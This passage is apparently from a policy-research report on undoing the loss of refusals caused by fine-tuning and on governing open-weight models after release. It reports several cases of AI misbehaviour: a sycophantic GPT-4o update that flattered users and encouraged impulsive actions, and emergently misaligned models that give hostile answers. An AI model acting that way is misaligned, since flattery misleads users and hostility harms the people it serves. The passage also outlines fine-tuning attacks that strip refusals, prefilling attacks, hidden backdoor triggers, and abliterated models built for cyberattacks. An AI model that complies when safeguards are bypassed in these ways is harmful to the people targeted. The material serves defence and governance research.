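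Supervised repair can work much better than this. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that had complied with none of the harmful requests in a benchmark called HEx-PHI. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless general instructions raised the attack success rate to between 60% and 86%. Training on ten safety examples brought it back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless instructions, 50 safety examples were enough. The models mostly kept their general ability, although one repaired version of Llama lost nearly 11 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

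The type of answer could explain much of the difference. One of the study's alignment sets consists of explicit refusals written by GPT-4o. If the repair examples were similar, they demonstrated the behaviour that the models had lost. The study also restored many refusals without training, by making the model begin its answer with "I'm sorry". This lowered the attack success rate from 60% to 2% in one damaged version of Llama and from 86% to 35% in another. A provider couldn't start every answer that way, but the result fits the view that harmless fine-tuning doesn't remove the ability to refuse.

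### ORPO for attack, DPO for repair

Supervised training gives a model one answer to imitate. Preference training gives it two answers to the same request x, a chosen one y_c and a rejected one y_r. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] ),

where π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the chosen answer by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. DPO works on this gap and doesn't train the model to reproduce the chosen answer word for word.

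Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) needs no reference model and includes imitation:

L_ORPO = L_SFT(y_c) + λ · L_OR.

L_SFT is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answer. L_OR falls as the odds of the chosen answer, P/(1 − P), rise relative to the odds of the rejected answer. λ balances the two terms.

Both methods can add or remove refusals, depending on which answers the trainer prefers. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared them with four supervised methods: LoRA, its variants QLoRA and AdaLoRA, and IA3, which trains even fewer parameters. They attacked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with 390 harmful questions, then tested each model on 1,900 others. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote.

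ORPO was the strongest attack. The four original models gave unsafe answers to 29% of the questions on average, and ORPO raised this to 75%, compared with 59% for LoRA and 42% for DPO. The gap was widest for Google's Gemma 2, which went from 2% to only 9% with LoRA but to 80% with ORPO. Supervised training of all of Gemma's weights raised its rate to 51%, so a model that resists one kind of fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to another.

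DPO was the most effective repair method overall. Its reference model, π_ref, was the damaged model, so DPO didn't need the original. The comparison covered only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2. DPO lost its lead on models that LoRA or QLoRA had damaged, which is an important exception because Microsoft's fine-tuning service uses a similar method. DPO also noticeably lowered Llama's scores on general tests but hardly affected Gemma's.

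Re-alignment can harm a model that was never misaligned. Most of the attacks had failed on Gemma, and re-aligning those versions with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made them less safe. Re-alignment can also make a model less capable. In the worst example that Zhang and colleagues describe, LoRA training on a safety dataset cut Llama's average score on four general tests from 78% to 56%. They attribute such losses to LoRA's effect on how well Llama follows instructions. So a provider shouldn't re-align every customer's model as a precaution, and should compare both safety and usefulness before and after re-alignment.

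Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast between ORPO and DPO to the data. An attacker's dataset typically pairs clearly harmful answers with refusals that all sound alike, a pattern a model can easily learn by imitation. Safety datasets are more varied, and often the chosen answer is only guaranteed to be less harmful than the rejected one. A model that imitates such answers learns their wording more than the preference behind them, while a model trained with DPO learns from the comparison. This would also explain why supervised training on PKU-SafeRLHF did so badly in Gong and colleagues' tests.

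### Repeated attack and repair

A customer who gets a repaired model back can attack it again. Gong and colleagues simulated three rounds of attack and repair, using LoRA training on ten harmful examples for each attack and SSRD for each repair. The attacks gradually became less effective, and SSRD kept restoring Llama's and Beaver's refusals, mostly without reducing their utility. Mistral was hard to repair in every round.

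Zhang and colleagues got less reassuring results from five rounds of attack and repair on Llama-3.1-8B, using ORPO for both. Their attacks also weakened from round to round, but so did the repairs, and the model's general ability declined modestly. With the weaker of their two safety datasets, the first repair lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds neither attacks nor repairs changed the share much, and it settled at about 77%. Even a repair that used the attack's own examples, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, didn't return the model to its earlier state.

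The way these corrections add up helps to explain the residue. An attack with a low-rank method changes a weight matrix *W* to *W* + *B₁A₁*, and a repair adds a second correction:

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

The repair exactly undoes the attack only if its weight update, B₂A₂, equals −B₁A₁, the negative of the attack's update. Nothing in training favors that solution, because many other updates also make the answers on the training examples look right. The part of the attack that the repair doesn't cancel stays in the weights, and each further round of attack and repair adds to it.

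SSRD may drift less because it uses the same record of the original model as its target in every round. But the two studies used different models, attacks and numbers of rounds, so they don't show that the fixed target is the reason.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other areas. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues with naming this effect emergent misalignment in 2025, when they studied models trained to write insecure code. Such a model may give harmful or hostile answers to innocent questions, which is closer to the broad sense of "misaligned" than a loss of refusals is. The two problems can occur separately. Rao and colleagues (discussed below) found no strong sign of misalignment when they tested emergently misaligned models on the StrongREJECT questions.

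Early work suggested that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct examples, even from a different field, suppressed the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code. It also notes that light fine-tuning may not fix all misaligned behaviour.

More recent studies disagree about what the repair does. *Correct, Don't Delete* summarises an experiment that re-aligned GPT-4o within 35 training steps, using either secure code or correct health advice. The researchers suggested that repair with examples from another field mainly suppresses the misalignment. The paper also cites Tennant and colleagues, who reversed the effect with correct advice and even with questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They found that ability recovered as well, so some of the apparent improvement in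 values may be regained competence.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a simpler problem with the evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice about the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At several points they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not seem to bring it back.

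But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made them similar in length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the repaired model became misaligned again when they repeated the risky training. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The experiment covers only one model, so it doesn't refute every earlier result, but a provider should not take a fast recovery as proof of a lasting one. When testing a repair method, the provider should also match the length and style of the repair data to those of the data that caused the damage.

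Steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's hidden states while it runs, has only partly repaired a misaligned model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 41% of the time. Steering it towards honesty, with a direction taken from the original model, lowered this to between 21% and 24%. The steered model also did better than the original on a separate test of honesty, so improvement on the trait a repair targets is weak evidence that the rest of the model's behaviour has been repaired.

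### Damage that plain questions miss

A repaired model can refuse direct requests and still be easier to manipulate than the original. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, because the training signal is strongest there and fades at later positions. If the repair restores only those tokens, the model may still continue a harmful answer that someone else has begun.

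Researchers tested prefilling attacks, which supply the beginning of a model's answer, on models whose safety had been damaged by harmless fine-tuning. Two existing methods of limiting the damage, SaLoRA and Safe LoRA, kept harmful answers to plain requests at 11% or less across the models tested, compared with 21% to 26% after ordinary fine-tuning. Yet prefilling succeeded 69% of the time with SaLoRA and 73% with Safe LoRA, compared with 47% for a model without fine-tuning. Some of these models would have looked fully intact if tested only with plain requests.

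Bach and colleagues propose a repair that also covers later parts of the answer. It identifies tokens that were more likely before safety training than after it, and trains the damaged model to make them less likely when it responds to harmful requests. This lowered the rate of harmful answers to plain requests to 1% or less in three models. Prefilling still succeeded 44.5% of the time, slightly below the rate for the undamaged model, so the repair removed the extra damage but not the original weakness to prefilling.

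SSRD could leave the same kind of damage, since it matches the hidden state only at the point where the answer begins. Gong and colleagues' test questions measure whether the model refuses when asked directly, so their results don't show whether this damage remains.

Backdoors are even harder to repair. A backdoored model complies with harmful requests only when a trigger is present and refuses them otherwise. Without the trigger in the training data, SSRD would have little distance to reduce, and supervised examples would mostly train the model to do what it already does. Further training may weaken the backdoor by chance, but a provider that doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is gone.

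### Repair or deletion?

A provider can delete a damaged model and give the customer the original again instead of repairing it. This is simple if the service uses LoRA and stores each customer's correction, *BA*, separately from the original weights, *W*. Removing *BA* from *W* + *BA* leaves exactly *W*, with none of the residue that builds up over repeated repairs. Repair makes sense only if the customer's part of the correction is worth keeping.

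| Response | Customer's work | Damage left in the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the model or restore the original | Lost | None from the fine-tuning | An honest customer has to start again |
| Retrain from the original with refusals mixed into the data | Mostly kept | Some erosion is possible | A second training job |
| Re-align the damaged model | Mostly kept if the method suits the model | Possibly hidden damage | A short training run and thorough tests |
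| Send harmful requests to a separate refusal system | Kept | All of it | Extra computing for each request |

Gong and colleagues present SSRD as a remedy for legitimate users. A provider that notices a dangerous model can revoke access at once, but if harmless data caused the damage, this punishes a customer who did nothing wrong. The provider can also suspend the model, serve the original during the repair, and release the repaired version once it passes its tests.

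Repairing a misaligned model takes a modest amount of computing. Many of the methods that are lighter than full re-alignment merge the damaged weights with safer ones, according to *TRACE* (2026). *Q-realign* (2026) combines the repair with quantisation, a routine step that stores the weights less precisely to save memory. It restored the alignment of a model with seven billion weights in under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

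A provider can also make a fine-tuned model safer without changing its weights. *HyperSafe* (2026) generates a small safety network for each fine-tuned model, based on how fine-tuning has changed the model's internal states. The network checks every prompt and triggers a refusal if the prompt is harmful. Otherwise, the customer's model answers. This reduced the rate of harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%, and accuracy on the customer's task stayed within 1% of its previous level on average. The network only filters prompts, so it protects only while the provider runs it alongside the model.

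The larger cost is the risk that the repair has missed something. In money terms, re-alignment is worthwhile when

V > C + p · H,

where V is what the customer would lose if the provider deleted the model, C is the cost of repair and testing, p is the probability that serious damage remains, and H is the harm that this damage would cause. If the customer still has the training data, V is roughly the price of another training job plus the delay. If V were $120, the average price of Egler and colleagues' training jobs, and the repair cost $20, a 1% chance of leaving damage that causes more than $10,000 of harm would make deletion the better choice.

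Repair makes the most sense when the damage was accidental. Nobody has hidden anything in the model, so p is lower, and a company that has tuned and tested its version for months may lose far more than $120 by discarding it. Repair also requires that the original model refused harmful requests reliably, as Llama did and Mistral did not. If the customer's data is available, the provider can avoid building on damaged weights by retraining the original model on that data with refusals mixed in, but it has to test the new model as carefully as a repaired one.

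If the customer made the model harmful on purpose, the provider should delete the model and close the account. The provider has no legitimate work to preserve, and a repaired model would give the attacker another chance. Deliberate attacks are also the most likely to include a hidden trigger.

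## What can be done after the weights are public?

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall or repair their copies. Hosting companies, model-sharing sites and the likely targets of misuse can still reduce the risk, but none of them can reach every copy.

### Why a developer can't undo a release

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. They uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing software and models, as Android Authority also reported. Nobody had found WizardLM 2 to be dangerous, but if they had, Microsoft could not have recalled the copies.

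A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can easily switch it off. Tse and colleagues still think filters are worth supplying because they prevent some accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give companies a starting point for their own safety systems.

A corrected version of a model protects only the people who install it. A flaw in a popular model can spread to many products built on it, and each product's maker has to adopt the fix separately. Someone who uses a model because its safeguards are weak has good reason to keep the old version. Updates can therefore reduce accidents but do little about deliberate misuse.

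OpenAI had a much easier task when it withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. None of them had to install anything, and those who liked the flattering version could not keep it.

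OpenAI's tests before the launch had missed the problem. The standard evaluations and a small trial with users looked good, and the company launched the model even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. A closed provider can correct such a mistake within days. OpenAI cannot do this for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues.

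### Companies that host downloaded models

Large models need expensive hardware, so many people use open-weight models through a hosting company. The host controls the machines and its copy of the weights, so it can protect its own service in most of the ways a closed provider can. It can test a model before offering it, re-align it if it has become less likely to refuse harmful requests, filter questions and answers, and close the accounts of customers who misuse it.

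The host OctoAI put WizardLM 2 online almost as soon as Microsoft released it. After Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI published its own test results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. A host can run a test that the developer skipped, although in this case customers already had access to the model.

A careful hosting company protects its customers and the people they might harm, but a customer it turns away can run the model at home or find a less careful company. Abliteration.ai, for example, charges $20 a month for access to open-weight models without safeguards, according to Mills (2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*).

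Many hosts and toolmakers also do little to prevent misuse. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's investigation of image tools on the site. Seven of the nine leading tools would undress a woman when given a plain prompt, and only 3% of tools had any moderation. These are image models, but a host could filter requests to them just as it could for a language model.

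Legal duties could give hosts a stronger reason to act. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes its "provider" and takes on legal obligations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models should also bear proportionate liability for foreseeable harm. That would expose a company such as Abliteration.ai to legal claims but would not affect hobbyists who share stripped models for free.

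### Removing modified models from sharing sites

Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one instead of removing the safeguards themselves. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. The count is rough because it may include several versions of the same model and miss models that lack both safeguards and such tags.

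In early October, Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from Z.AI, which had published the weights only after vetted security partners tested the model. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed.

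Comparable models stayed online after the takedown. In November, the same uploader still offered an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3, which was available to anyone who accepted certain conditions. A different uploader's version of GLM-5.3 was described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its creators said they had tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left others online.

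Hugging Face's policy prohibits content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. A model without refusals may not fit this description, because it answers harmless questions as readily as harmful ones. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who made a popular tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". This argument is somewhat convincing for a general-purpose model but barely convincing for one that its maker advertises as a tool for attacks.

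According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the policy also lets Hugging Face restrict or remove a model case by case, even if the model doesn't clearly fall into a prohibited category. The clause gives no criteria or procedure for these decisions, so outsiders can't predict them or easily check whether the company is consistent.

Finding the models is also a problem. Hugging Face relies partly on users to flag violations, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. It also has uploads scanned for malicious code, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner explains in *Hugging Face*. These scans can detect a virus hidden in a model's files, but not whether the model would help someone write one. Checking for that requires prompting the model, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet has the infrastructure to evaluate thousands of varied models reliably.

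Even if a site removes every dangerous model, users may upload them elsewhere. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on image models of real people and gave uploaders a short time before removal. Users organised an archive and re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance notice made the archiving easier, so a site that removes dangerous models should do it without warning.

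Takedowns are still useful against people who wouldn't remove a model's safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could do this on their own, but that offering such models to everyone is different. A model without safeguards will probably reach fewer casual users on an obscure forum than if it appears in a search on the largest sharing site.

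### Tracing where a model came from

A site or court may need to know which model a modified version came from before acting against it. Uploaders can rename a model and omit its origin from the description, but developers and researchers have several ways to trace it.

A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies a model or its output. In one common design for text, the program that runs the model secretly favours half of the possible words at each step, and a secret key determines which half. Ordinary text should contain about as many favoured words as others. For a text of T words with g favoured ones, the detector calculates

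z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

If 140 of 200 words are favoured, when chance would give about 100, the z-score is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. Fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts would score that high. But the program that chooses the words adds the watermark, and someone with the weights can use a different program.

A developer can instead build the watermark into the weights. One way is to train the model to give a particular answer to a secret question. The developer can then put this question to a suspicious online service without seeing its weights. Another way is to add a faint secret pattern S to the original weights W and publish W + εS, where ε is a small number. If someone fine-tunes the model, the weights become W + εS + Δ. The developer subtracts W and compares the rest with S:

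⟨εS + Δ, S⟩ = ε‖S‖² + ⟨Δ, S⟩.

The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to change the weights much in the direction of a secret pattern, so the second term should be small and the first should reveal the watermark. Distillation defeats this method because it trains a new model on the old one's answers, and the new weights never contained S.

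Heritage inference can identify which model another was derived from without any preparation by the developer. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's weights close to their original values, while models that start from different random weights don't have this similarity. Researchers have used this difference to reconstruct models' family trees from weights alone and to test whether two models were trained independently.

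The table compares what these methods can establish and is based largely on Casper and colleagues' review. It includes proof of training, in which a developer uses cryptography to show how it trained a model.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in generated text | A particular model probably wrote the text | Users can switch off the program that adds it; versions built into the weights may not survive fine-tuning, merging or compression |
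| Secret behaviour or pattern in the weights | A model is probably a copy or descendant | Distillation or a combination of several modifications |
| Heritage inference | Two models probably share an ancestor | Merged models, distillation and deliberate disguise |
| Proof of training | The developer followed a stated procedure, such as leaving out certain data | Far too much computing for large models |

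None of these methods identifies the person who misused a model. A developer could put a different watermark in each customer's copy, which might reveal who leaked it, but a public download gives everyone the same file. Tracing every model on a site also takes a lot of computing. Checking two million models against just ten possible ancestors would take 20 million comparisons, and new models arrive every day.

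Developers don't appear to use these methods much. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance measures in the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025 and six image and video models that people often use for deepfakes. Some developers may have added a watermark without disclosing it, but a sharing site can't check for a watermark it doesn't know about. Tse and colleagues still think that watermarks and heritage inference make anonymous misuse harder, because an uploader has to put some effort into defeating them.

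### Licences

A licence sets the legal conditions for using a model. Some developers forbid uses such as surveillance, and Hugging Face has promoted a family of "responsible AI" licences with similar restrictions. A licence doesn't stop anyone from running the model, but it can give the developer a legal claim against someone who breaks the terms.

These restrictions tend to disappear as people modify and share a model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2.14 million repositories on Hugging Face as they stood in October 2025. They found 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants through up to ten rounds of modification. The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction roughly followed

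R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31),

where h is the number of rounds. On this curve, about 59% still display one after the first round, 35% after the second and 20% after the third. At seven rounds, only 9% of descendants had enough public information for an outsider to work out which restrictions applied.

The restriction may still apply even if the notice is missing, and a court might enforce it. But a company that downloads the seventh-generation version in good faith may have no way of knowing the restriction exists.

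More terms disappear when programmers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of transitions from model to application replaced restrictive clauses with more permissive terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written for machine learning, many of which prohibit certain uses, survived only 4.2% of such transitions. It advises rights holders to add a contract or restrict who can download the model.

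Model-sharing sites could preserve more licence information. Xu and colleagues compared two possible rules. Automatically copying the parent model's licence would need almost complete enforcement, partly because some model family trees have no licence to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence would help even with moderate enforcement.

Better records would mainly influence businesses that want to obey the law. A company with a reputation and assets to lose may avoid a prohibited use because the developer could sue it. Someone planning fraud or a cyberattack is already prepared to break criminal law, so they are unlikely to worry about a licence.

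### Strengthening the targets of misuse

Another approach is to make misuse less harmful. Companies that make DNA to order can check requested sequences for dangerous genes. Network operators can improve their defences, and schools can teach people to recognise manipulation. These measures also help against jailbroken closed models and attackers who don't use AI.

Defenders can use open-weight models too, but Tse and colleagues caution that this lowers overall risk only if defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

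*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes the stronger claim that closing access to open models would push the problem into places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption, which people can copy instantly, rather than to centrifuges, which are physical. It therefore recommends that governments focus on the hardware that runs the models, with safeguards against using chip controls for censorship or repression. The argument is convincing for models that are already public, because no rule can recall every copy, but weaker for unreleased models, whose developers can still keep the weights private.

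Protection works best where an attacker has to get past someone who can stop them, such as a DNA supplier. Harassment and fake nude images can reach their victims without any such check. The burden of protection also falls on hospitals, small businesses and others who had no say in the release, and some of them will be slow to act.

### Evidence that harm has fallen

No study from 2026 seems to measure whether takedowns, hosts' filters, watermarks, licences or stronger defences reduced harm from modified open-weight models. Researchers have instead counted models stripped of their safeguards and missing licences, which are easier to observe. Tse and colleagues describe the methods for monitoring models after release as underdeveloped.

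A sharing site such as Hugging Face could supply some of the missing evidence by comparing downloads of similar stripped models before and after a takedown to see whether users switched to another one. It could not count copies that people share privately, but even partial data would help show whether removing one model out of thousands achieves anything.
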